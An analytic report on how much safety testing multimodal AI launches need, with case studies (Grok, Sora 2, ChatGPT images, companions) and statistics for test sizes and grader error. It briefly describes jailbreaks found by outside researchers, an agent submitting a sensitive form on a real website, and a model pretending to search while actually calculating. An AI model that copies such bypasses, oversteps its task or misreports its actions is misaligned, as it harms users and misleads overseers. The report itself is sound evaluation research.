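The best argument against equal testing is that a developer should concentrate on what has changed. OpenAI (2025) took this approach with GPT-4o's image generator, focusing on its "marginal risks", the risks it added to those of existing products. GPT-Live can't run code by itself, so replaying 54,218 coding tasks with it would waste time. Since refusals carry over well to speech, a fairly small sample of spoken requests may be enough to check them.

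Native tests can also burden people in a way that text tests don't. In a questionnaire by Savoldi and colleagues, 61.5% of the 52 researchers surveyed were uncomfortable with releasing recordings of themselves speaking harmful content, and only half agreed to release theirs. If developers had to use as many real recordings as typed prompts, many more people would have to record themselves speaking harmful content, often to confirm what text tests had already shown.

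The standard for text testing also changes. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models scored almost perfectly on them. If another team had based its voice or image tests on OpenAI's older text tests, it would have copied some that no longer revealed much.

Testing a new modality only as much as text could also be too little. A developer could run a million typed prompts without learning how its model responds to a child's voice.

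It would therefore be a mistake to judge a launch by whether it had as many tests as a flagship text model. But a developer can concentrate on new risks only if it knows which earlier test results still hold. The benchmarks suggest that models often still refuse plainly harmful requests when they are spoken, but are often less reliable at protecting secrets and less safe when they handle combined inputs or use tools.

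A developer can check this with fairly little work by giving the new product the same sample of requests in both the old and new forms. Of the voice, image, video and agent launches in the table, OpenAI published scores from such a comparison only for GPT-4o's voice.

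## What went wrong after launch, and would more testing have caught it?

More testing might have prevented several well-known failures of image, video and voice products. It probably would not have prevented the largest, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted millions of sexualised pictures around the turn of 2026. Former employees say the company had plenty of warning.

| Failure | Known scale | Most likely cause | Would more testing have helped? |
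|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: sexualised edits of photographs | 1.8 to 3 million images in 9 to 11 days | Known risk accepted | Very little |
| Sora 2: videos of dead celebrities | Unknown | Policy choice | Very little |
| Sora 2: violent videos | Dozens from one account | Known weakness in a filter | Somewhat |
| Sora 2: false news reports | 16 of 20 requests in an outside test | No published test | Yes |
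| ChatGPT: gruesome pictures from an innocent prompt | Unknown | Missing type of test | Yes |
| Grok companions: emotional reliance | Unknown | Deliberate design | No |
| Claude: sensitive form sent on a real website | Minimal harm, according to Anthropic | Unrealistic tests | Yes, if more realistic |

### Grok: a risk the company knew about

Users of X (formerly Twitter) can ask Grok's account there to alter a photograph. Grok began offering image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger,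 Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate a total of about 3 million sexualised images, including those of men and children.

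The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which suggests about 23,000 overall. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the group didn't look at what users had asked for. The group's estimate therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of invented ones.

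*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports former employees' accounts of what the company knew beforehand. One, who worked on the image generator, had often seen requests to "undress" someone since spring 2025 and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images. xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

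The 90% figure is one anonymous person's estimate, but even if Grok had complied only half the time, ten test requests would have had a 99.9% chance of revealing the problem. xAI could have discovered this without a larger testing budget, but it needed someone with the authority and the will to delay the launch.

A small test could still have exposed one technical gap. X mainly found child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, and a newly altered photograph wouldn't match anything in it. X could have used altered pictures of consenting adults to test legally whether its filters recognised new images.

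X should also have covered Grok in its annual risk reports under EU law. It had published three, but Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none assessed the chatbot. One report rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". A bigger budget for that assessment would have achieved little if X still left out the new feature.

The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed Grok's features before deploying them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ofcom, the British regulator, was also still investigating X in October (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

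X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January. About a week later, it said it would stop Grok's account on X from making pictures of real people in revealing clothes, but Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented.

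The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok. Virginia's attorney general argues that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", and cites published instructions for Grok to "assume good intent". If the former employee's estimate is roughly right, most users did not need to trick Grok, which supports Virginia's account.

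### Sora 2: failures with different causes

OpenAI launched Sora 2 by invitation on 30 September 2025. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), it said that it took measures to block depictions of public figures and had red-teamed the product for new risks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some users got round the limits on likenesses within hours.

OpenAI restricted videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers only after estates and an actors' union complained, according to Fortune (2025). All three men are dead, and the launch announcement didn't say whether the ban on public figures covered the dead. If OpenAI had chosen to allow such videos, they would have appeared even if its filters had worked perfectly.

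The copyright problem came more clearly from a policy choice. OpenAI first told copyright holders to opt out if they didn't want their work to appear in videos, according to Creative Bloq. A tester who grades videos against a company's rules can't easily discover that the rules are wrong. OpenAI would have learned more by asking estates and studios about its plans than by testing more prompts.

404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* describes an X account that began posting dozens of violent videos in mid-October, most of them showing a "teenage girl". The videos broke OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI already knew that its filters missed 4.9% of violent test videos.

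At that rate, someone would need more than 700 attempts to get three dozen such videos past the filters, so the person behind the account had probably found wording that worked much more often. More red teaming might have found the same wording, but that would have helped only if OpenAI had then improved the filters.

False news videos are the best argument for more testing of Sora 2. In *OpenAI’s Sora*, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reports asking Sora for videos supporting 20 false claims. Sora refused only four of the requests. One of the videos it made showed a news broadcaster reporting a nonexistent ban on money transfers by migrants.

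NewsGuard chose the claims, so the result doesn't show how Sora handled ordinary requests. But even allowing for chance, Sora would probably have made videos for more than half of claims like these. OpenAI had published a score for political persuasion but none for invented news reports. OpenAI could have run the same test in a day. It may have run something similar and accepted the result, in which case this was the same kind of failure as Grok's.

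Some problems also depend on the type of account. In November, Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) reported that teenagers' accounts could be used to make videos about school shootings, self-harm and drug abuse. Ekō is a campaign group critical of OpenAI, but it was right to test through teenagers' accounts, because a developer can't otherwise learn whether its protections for teenagers work.

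OpenAI changed the product quickly, and on 5 October it let users restrict how other people's videos could use their likeness. By the eighth day, users were complaining that they could hardly make anything without an error, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. If OpenAI had tested several filter settings before launch, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, it could have found a stricter setting that blocked less legitimate work.

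The consumer group Public Citizen accused OpenAI of rushing Sora 2 out ahead of competitors and demanded that the company withdraw it. A later launch would have left more time to find the gaps in the safeguards against false news and violence, but it would have changed the copyright policy only if OpenAI had used the time to reconsider it.

### ChatGPT: gruesome pictures from an innocent prompt

The BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that in 2026 the British security company Mindgard slightly altered a prompt people had shared for making funny pictures, and ChatGPT responded with scenes of violence. One picture showed a dead young woman covered in blood, and another a frightened woman tied up and gagged. The women were invented, and the prompt hadn't said what the pictures should show.

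Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May. ChatGPT Images 2.0 had launched on 21 April, the date of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The BBC doesn't name the image model involved, but OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 suggest why this kind of prompt is a problem. OpenAI wrote every test prompt to produce a forbidden picture, so each one contained something the prompt filter could recognise.

The filter that checks prompts has much less to detect when a prompt looks harmless. In standard mode, the two filters together missed 3.9% of the harmful pictures, but the image filter alone missed 12.7%. In thinking mode, the image filter alone missed 23%. OpenAI's combined figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the filters miss harmful pictures produced from harmless-looking prompts.

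Another 3,000 openly harmful prompts probably wouldn't have revealed this weakness. OpenAI could instead collect popular prompts, make small changes to each, and run the resulting images through its existing automated grader. This would be fairly cheap, and other developers could use the same prompts. In July, Mindgard also got sexual and violent images from Grok with a simple prompt that never explicitly asked for them, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

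OpenAI's response was weak too. Mindgard received only an automated reply to its report. OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but the researchers got round those with further small changes. Part of a testing budget should therefore pay for people to read outside reports, reproduce the problems and test the fixes against variations.

No amount of testing would find every such prompt. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on evaluating AI models, told the BBC that the work was "a game of cat and mouse". That is a reason to measure both how many weaknesses a developer finds before launch and how quickly it fixes those that are reported.

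### Companions and agents

The strongest evidence about emotional reliance concerns a product deliberately designed to encourage it. In 2025, xAI released Ani, an animated companion that users could chat with. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained xAI's instructions for Ani, which included "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and a demand for the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion's instructions were to create a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now".

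Musk was also promoting a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. A test for emotional reliance might only have confirmed that Ani worked as intended. Siddiqui and colleagues documented xAI's aims but did not measure how many people became dependent, so the size of the harm is unknown.

GPT-Live is a stronger argument for more testing, because OpenAI was trying to reduce emotional reliance and a larger test could have shown whether it succeeded.

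Prepared prompts still can't show what happens after weeks of use. If 1 in 1,000 people became dependent after a month, a month-long trial with 100 people would have about a 90% chance of seeing no cases. A developer would need to follow a much larger group of consenting users after launch.

Agents can also fail in circumstances that testers don't think to imitate. Anthropic found the case of Claude submitting a sensitive form through its own evaluations and internal use, so it wasn't strictly a failure after launch. But Claude made the mistake on a real website, which supports putting more effort into realistic tests and checking records of real use. These would have been much more useful than more copies of the same simulated mailbox.

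### Can a staged release replace some of this testing?

A developer can use a staged release to learn what users want to do while limiting how many people can do it. Before launch, xAI could have measured how often Grok complied with requests to undress someone, but it would have had trouble predicting that the number of images would rise fourteenfold in days.

Developers can hold back features as well as limit who gets access. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory, and waited almost six months before letting Sora 2 users animate photographs of family and friends. The wait gave OpenAI time to learn from an easier case, videos of people who had agreed to appear.

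OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended releasing Sora 2 and adjusting it afterwards. In an interview quoted in The National's *Innovation or digital deception?* (2025), he said people would adapt quickly to fake videos and that "getting society inoculated" probably had some value. This is plausible, since someone who has seen many obvious fakes may be more suspicious of a convincing one, but it doesn't help a person whose face is in the video.

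An invitation system limits who can make videos but not who can watch or appear in them. Sora 2 reached third place on Apple's App Store within days despite requiring an invitation, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 is putting safety and censorship to the test* (2025). People also reposted its videos on TikTok and X, where viewers didn't need an invitation.

A small first stage would also have been a poor answer to Grok's problem. If xAI had opened image editing to 1% of users and they had behaved the same way, Grok would still have posted about 18,000 sexualised images of women in nine days. Even a small trial could have affected people who had never agreed to take part, such as the woman Conger and colleagues quote, who found a sexualised image of herself on 5 January and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission".

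When outsiders can be harmed, a developer should therefore limit who can appear in the output before it considers how many people can use the tool. Sora's cameo feature did this by requiring a person to record their own face and choose who could use it. xAI could have let people edit only photographs of themselves at first. Limiting Grok's image tools to paying users reduced the number of images but gave no extra protection to the people in them.

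Staged release works much better when the users bear most of the risk and know they are taking part, as in the Be My Eyes trial of GPT-4V.

### Failures make news

Journalists rarely report that a product caused no trouble. If GPT-4o's filter against imitated voices has prevented a thousand fraudulent calls, no news story covers them. Incident databases can have the same bias when they draw on news coverage. OECD's *OpenAI's Sora Sparks Deepfake Crisis and Emotional Harm* (2025), for example, is an entry built from news articles.

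Public failures are also easier to count. Researchers could measure Grok's output because it posted the pictures on X. Outsiders can't count the images people make privately in an app, the users who become dependent on a voice assistant, or the mistakes an agent makes in someone's mailbox. Most of the best-documented cases therefore involve pictures or videos, but this doesn't show that developers test image and video features less well than voice or tools.

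Some groups that publicise failures have an interest in doing so. Mindgard sells red teaming, and Ekō campaigns against the companies it investigates. The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon draw heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence about what Grok did.

Early alarm can also prove exaggerated. A researcher told NPR (2025) that people had panicked about deepfakes a few years earlier, but "society hasn't really decayed" because of them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same researcher was "speechless" at the quality of Sora's videos.

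These cases are good evidence of how particular failures happened, but not of how often launches fail. To estimate that, researchers would need to choose a group of launches in advance, record what each developer tested, and follow every launch for the same length of time, including those that never made the news.

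## How many tests does a new modality need?

The number of tests depends on what the developer wants to show. About 300 tests without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that speech is nearly as safe as text takes about 1,500 prompts in each form, or fewer if both forms use the same prompts. Ordinary test sets are too small to measure failures as rare as one in a million, so developers have to estimate the rate of those failures indirectly.

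### When a test finds no failures

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, which at this level is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

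With more than about 30 tests, this is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

For example, Sunburst, one of OpenAI's Images 2.5 models, had a failure rate of 0.00% on extremism prompts. The published percentages suggest there were 39 of these prompts, though 78 would also fit. The true failure rate on prompts like them could still be about 7% if there were 39, or about 4% if there were 78.

With 39 prompts, Images 2.0's single failure gives an upper limit of about 12%, so both models could have the same true rate.

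Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean tests a developer needs to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence:

| Failure rate to rule out | Independent tests, all passed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score on it rules out failure rates above about 0.14%. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts, and a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

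Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. A model that fails on 1% of prompts would have about a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is good evidence against failures that common. But each result covers only prompts like those in the test, so a clean result on violence is weak evidence about fraud. A developer that wants the same assurance for eight kinds of harm needs eight sets of 299 prompts.

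### When a test finds some failures

In standard mode, the filters in OpenAI's Images 2.0 missed 27 of 685 harmful pictures, or 3.9% (95% confidence interval roughly 2.7% to 5.7%). In thinking mode, they missed 58 of 464, or 12.5% (about 9.8% to 15.8%). The thinking-mode interval is calculated as if the pictures were independent, but they weren't, because OpenAI had rerun the same prompts. Even if that interval were 50% wider, the two would not overlap, so the filters almost certainly missed a larger share in thinking mode.

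The precision of these figures depends on the number of harmful pictures, not the number of prompts. At thinking mode's rate of 6.7%, OpenAI would have needed about 10,000 pictures to collect 685 harmful ones. At a rate of 1%, it would have needed 68,500.

### Why repeats add less than new prompts

OpenAI's 6,944 thinking-mode pictures came from 3,112 prompts, so they gave less information than pictures from 6,944 different prompts would have. A filter that misses one picture of a scene will probably miss the next one too.

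Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of noise: the choice of prompts, and the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. With *n* prompts, each run *K* times:

variance of the average score = (variance between prompts + variance between answers ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Repeats reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, in which prompts range evenly from very easy to very hard, running every prompt twice reduces the variance by a third, while using twice as many prompts would halve it. Even unlimited repeats would reduce it by only two-thirds, the same reduction as tripling the number of prompts.

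Another formula gives the number of independent tests that a set of related ones is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of tests in each related group, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). In one of Kaur's examples, with groups of 25 and a *ρ* of only 0.1, every 100 tests give about as much information as 29 independent ones. If *ρ* was 0.5 for OpenAI's repeated prompts, the 6,944 pictures gave about as much information as 4,300 independent ones.

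Rewordings, translations and different voices cause the same problem. Miller found that, for a test that translates the same maths questions into many languages, the true standard error was 1.9 times the naive estimate. A developer that has 100 prompts read in 27 voices gets 2,700 recordings. These are useful for comparing the voices, but they may measure what the model refuses only slightly more precisely than 100 recordings would.

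Repeats are more useful for learning what happens when a user tries again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Anyone using an image generator can also retry a prompt, so a developer should run at least some of its test prompts many times.

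Running each prompt a few times also helps to classify it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts, and it recommends at least three runs per prompt.

### Does text safety carry over?

A developer that adds speech to a text model wants to know whether its existing text results still hold. An ordinary significance test is a poor way to find out, because it can easily miss a real difference when the sample is small.

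OpenAI, for example, compared Images 2.5 with Images 2.0 using a McNemar test, which considers only the prompts on which the two models had different outcomes. At the usual 5% level, the test can find a significant difference only if there are at least six such prompts, and if there are exactly six, they must all favour the same model. If there were 39 extremism prompts, Images 2.0 would have had to fail on at least six of them (15%) before even a perfect score for Images 2.5 counted as a significant improvement.

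Medical researchers have a better method, called a non-inferiority trial, for showing that a new treatment is nearly as good as an old one. They decide in advance on a margin, the most by which the new treatment may be worse. As *Through the looking glass* explains, the treatment passes only if even the worst value in the confidence interval for the difference is within that margin. A small, noisy trial has a wide interval, so the treatment usually fails.

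For two sets of separate prompts, the number needed in each form is approximately:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ margin²

The *p*s are the expected safety scores for text and speech. The 1.645 allows at most a 5% chance of passing speech that is less safe than text by the full margin, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing speech that is exactly as safe. If both scores are 95% and the margin is 2 points, *n* is about 1,470.

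The formula slightly underestimates how many tests are needed. For scores of 90% and a margin of 5 points, it gives 445, while the medical sample-size program described in *artbin* gives 457.

The developer can save a lot of work by using the same prompts in both forms. Some prompts are hard however the user delivers them, and pairing removes this shared difficulty from the comparison. Suppose text and speech each fail on 5% of prompts, and 3% of prompts defeat both. The two forms then disagree on only 4% of prompts, and the calculation becomes:

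*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.04 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 620

The number needed changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Situation | Prompts in each form |
|---|---|
| Both 95% safe, 2-point margin, same prompts | 620 |
| Both 95% safe, 2-point margin, separate prompts | 1,470 |
| Both 95% safe, 1-point margin, separate prompts | 5,900 |
| Text 95%, speech really 94%, 2-point margin, separate prompts | 6,400 |
| Both 99.5% safe, 0.2-point margin, separate prompts | 15,400 |

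The margin can't be calculated from statistics alone, because it is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. A two-point margin allows speech to fail 40% more often than text when text fails 5% of the time, and five times as often when text fails 0.5% of the time, so the last row uses a smaller margin.

OpenAI's safety scores for GPT-4o were 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio. If OpenAI used 1,000 separate prompts for each, the 95% interval for the difference would run from audio being 0.1 percentage points safer to 4.1 points less safe. If the true rates were 0.95 and 0.93, audio would be exactly at the limit of a test that allowed it to be 2 points less safe, and it would pass only about 5% of the time, however many prompts OpenAI used.

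OpenAI made the audio prompts by converting text prompts, so it could have published a paired result. It only needed to add how many prompts failed only in text, only in audio, and in both.

A developer can also check the comparison by running the text prompts twice and comparing the two sets of answers. Any difference between them must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of check and limits fixed in advance.

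Pairing also makes it more useful to run each prompt several times. It removes much of the noise from the choice of prompts, so a larger share of the remaining noise comes from variation in the model's answers to the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this variation was usually the larger source of noise in paired comparisons, so averaging several answers per prompt could make a test considerably more sensitive.

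### When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how an imperfect automated grader changes the result:

reported rate = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true rate

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and its grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. The reported failure rate is 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.01, or about 1.9%. The developer would think the model fails nearly twice as often as it does, and slightly more than half of the flagged replies would be safe.

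The developer can reverse the formula to recover the true rate, but only if it knows the grader's error rates. To measure them, people have to label a sample of replies. If the grader wrongly flagged ten of 1,000 replies that people had labeled safe, its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A reported rate of 1.9% would then fit a true rate between about 0.1% and 1.6%, even if the catch rate were known exactly. With one false alarm in 100 checked replies, the range would be too wide to be useful.

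Feng and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by making the pass mark stricter when there are fewer human labels. They also show that if the grader is poor enough, the developer gets a more reliable answer from the small human-labelled sample alone.

When failures are rare, it is often simpler to have people check every flag. In 10,000 replies, the grader in the example would flag about 189, of which 90 would be real failures. Reviewing these removes the false alarms but doesn't find the ten failures the grader missed. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged replies would probably contain only one of those ten.

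Grader errors can do more damage when a developer compares modalities. Suppose text and speech both fail 5% of the time. The grader catches 90% of the text failures but only 60% of the spoken ones, because it works from a transcript, which leaves out tone of voice. With a false-alarm rate of 1% for both, the measured failure rates would be 5.5% for text and 4.0% for speech. Speech would look safer, and a larger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. People therefore need to label a sample from each modality and listen to the audio when they label speech.

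The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions also add noise. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), ignoring this noise made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in tests on safety and ideology. If OpenAI's grader for Images 2.0 had the same problem, the interval around 3.9% should be at least twice as wide.

### Estimating kinds of failure that nobody has seen

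A new modality may fail in ways that the testers haven't thought of. Software-testing researchers estimate how likely this is with a method borrowed from ecologists, who used it to estimate how many species they had yet to find. Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes, according to *STADS* (2018).

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives the formula, known as the Good-Turing estimate:

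chance that the next test reveals a new kind = kinds seen exactly once ÷ tests run

Suppose a developer samples 2,000 voice conversations from a trial and sorts the failures into kinds. If six kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is about 6 ÷ 2,000, or 0.3%. This works because the more kinds testers have seen only once, the more kinds they probably have yet to see.

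Böhme also gives formulas for deciding whether to continue testing. If the developer has seen another three kinds exactly twice, the estimate from these formulas is that about six kinds remain unseen. Another 2,000 conversations should reveal about four of these and reduce the chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind from 0.3% to about 0.1%.

The estimate is usually accurate for large samples, but its guarantee is weak. With 2,000 tests, the error bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) is about 11 percentage points at 95% confidence. The developer would need a million tests to lower that bound to about half a point.

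The estimate also depends on how testers define a kind of failure. If they count every wording of a scam separately, many kinds will appear only once and the estimate will be higher than if they group all scams together, which makes it low. A useful rule is to count two failures as the same kind if the same fix would stop both.

A developer that checks the estimate every day and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop because of luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than a standard Good-Turing limit that is valid for only one check.

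### Forecasting rare failures after launch

The Good-Turing estimate covers new kinds of failure. A developer may also want to know how often a known kind will happen among billions of requests when it has tested only a thousand.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by measuring each request's chance of producing a harmful answer. A request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but the forecast uses its 0.1% chance of a harmful answer. The team takes the ten riskiest requests in the test and converts each chance *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The team can extend this line to forecast how risky the worst request will be in a much larger set.

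In one set of misuse tests, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. This is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-thousand problem from a one-in-a-million one, but the team checked its forecasts only up to about a thousandfold increase in requests. OpenAI's Images 2.0 test used 3,112 prompts, and people make 4 billion pictures each week, which is more than a million times as many.

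Measuring such small chances takes many runs. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by making an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples, they could estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so developers can use it but most outside testers can't.

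*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's more direct approach for chat, which is to take real conversations with an older model and have the new model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

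With this approach, a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. A company launching its first voice model also has no earlier voice conversations to replay, so it can't use this method until a staged release has produced some. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method still works after a sudden change in what a model can do.

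### When attackers adapt

Both kinds of estimate assume that future requests will resemble the tests. This is reasonable for honest users, whose habits change fairly slowly, but attackers look for whatever works and repeat it. Even if the estimated chance of meeting a new kind of failure is 0.3% per conversation, an attacker who finds one can share the wording, and thousands of people may use it the next day.

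Red-team results are also unsuitable for the Good-Turing estimate. A red teamer who finds a weakness usually tries it again, so a kind of failure seen once is soon seen several times. The estimate then falls, although the testers are no closer to finding the remaining weaknesses. Li and colleagues' method can correct for tests that differ from real use, but only if the developer knows how they differ, and nobody knows in advance what attackers will try.

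Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that attackers don't change their requests in response to the model's answers. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The worst of 90,000 randomly generated requests may therefore be much less dangerous than one an attacker has spent a week improving. Testers can search for such requests themselves, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the search doesn't show how likely the failure is.

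Kaur's solution is to count 100 prompts from one expert, each based on the last reply, as a single test of whether a skilled attacker can succeed. If 16 experts work separately and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a similar expert would succeed is about 17%, even if they sent thousands of prompts between them.

The developer also needs to know whether these experts would have succeeded against an unsafe model. Kaur suggests checking this by giving them one. If they break unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time, a single failed attack is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. In Kaur's example, it takes about 4,400 fixed prompts to provide as much evidence about a rare failure. If the experts instead break acceptable models 85% of the time, a failed attack is only one and a half times as likely with an acceptable model,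 so it is very little evidence that the model is acceptable.

Skilled attackers can therefore provide strong evidence from a few attempts, but bringing the upper limit down to 1% would still take 299 separate attacks without a success. At 40 hours each, that is about six years of full-time work for one expert.

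## How should a limited testing budget be divided?

No developer can spend six years of expert time on every kind of harm in every modality, so developers have to decide which tests to shrink and which to skip. They could test each modality as deeply as text, test only new risks, or allocate tests by how people use the product or by how much harm it could do. Each of these rules works in some cases and fails badly in others. A combination can do better by using a formula to divide the ordinary tests and setting fixed minimums for severe harms.

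### Equal depth with text

This rule is easy to explain and hard for a company to bend. It also deals with users who switch modalities. If a company tests typed requests thoroughly and spoken ones lightly, the invoice fraudster can make the same request by voice. OpenAI used similar language about GPT-Live, whose safeguards it designed to be "on par with the existing safety stack for text models", but that goal applies to the safeguards rather than the amount of testing.

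Testing every modality in equal depth wastes money when a new one barely changes what the model receives. Suppose a developer adds a dictation button that turns speech into text, which the user can correct before sending. Repeating every text test through the button would mostly send the same words to the same model.

An equal split can mean equal numbers of tests or equal spending. Suppose the budget is 10,000 units, and a test costs 1 unit in text, 4 in speech and 9 in images. Equal numbers would mean 714 tests in each form, with 64% of the budget spent on images. Equal spending would buy 3,333 text tests but only 370 image tests.

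### Only the added risk

Testing only the risks that a new capability adds saves scarce experts from repeating old work, and system cards openly describe risk in these terms. OpenAI described the "marginal risks" of GPT-4o's image generator, and it asked the red teamers testing the model's voice to concentrate on risks "introduced by audio input and generation".

But the answer depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that AI companies have no shared baseline and often compare their models with competitors'. Two companies could then take turns releasing voice models, each slightly better at imitating people than the other's latest, and truthfully report a small added risk each time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially.

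### In proportion to use

If tests resemble what people do with a product, the results should predict what users will experience. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports good evidence that this holds for chat. Its forecasts of how often a model would misbehave after launch were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour became much more or less common after a launch, the simulation predicted the change better than OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* includes both kinds of test.

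This rule fails for rare behaviour. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The rule also fails for new features, such as custom voices, because a plan based on past use would give them no tests.

### In proportion to possible harm

A harm-based rule corrects this by giving more tests to whatever could do the most damage. The severe-risk sections of system cards follow a version of this rule, since they cover biological weapons and cyberattacks regardless of how often users ask about them.

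But following the rule literally would leave almost no tests for smaller harms. The invoice fraud cost $200,000, while California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic damage at $1 billion. If a developer divided 10,000 tests between the two in proportion to the possible loss, the fraud would get two tests, even though it might happen every week and the catastrophe might never happen.

### A formula from survey statistics

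A better rule would consider use, harm and cost together. Survey statisticians faced a similar problem when deciding how many people to interview in each region of a country. Jerzy Neyman published the standard solution in 1934, and Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, ranks it among the top advances in sampling theory.

To apply it, the developer divides its tests into cells. A cell could be a whole modality, or something narrower such as spoken requests for help with fraud. For each cell *h*, the developer needs:

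- *w*, the weight, which is expected use multiplied by the severity of a failure
- *p*, the failure rate
- *c*, the cost of one test
- *n*, the number of tests, which the formula will determine

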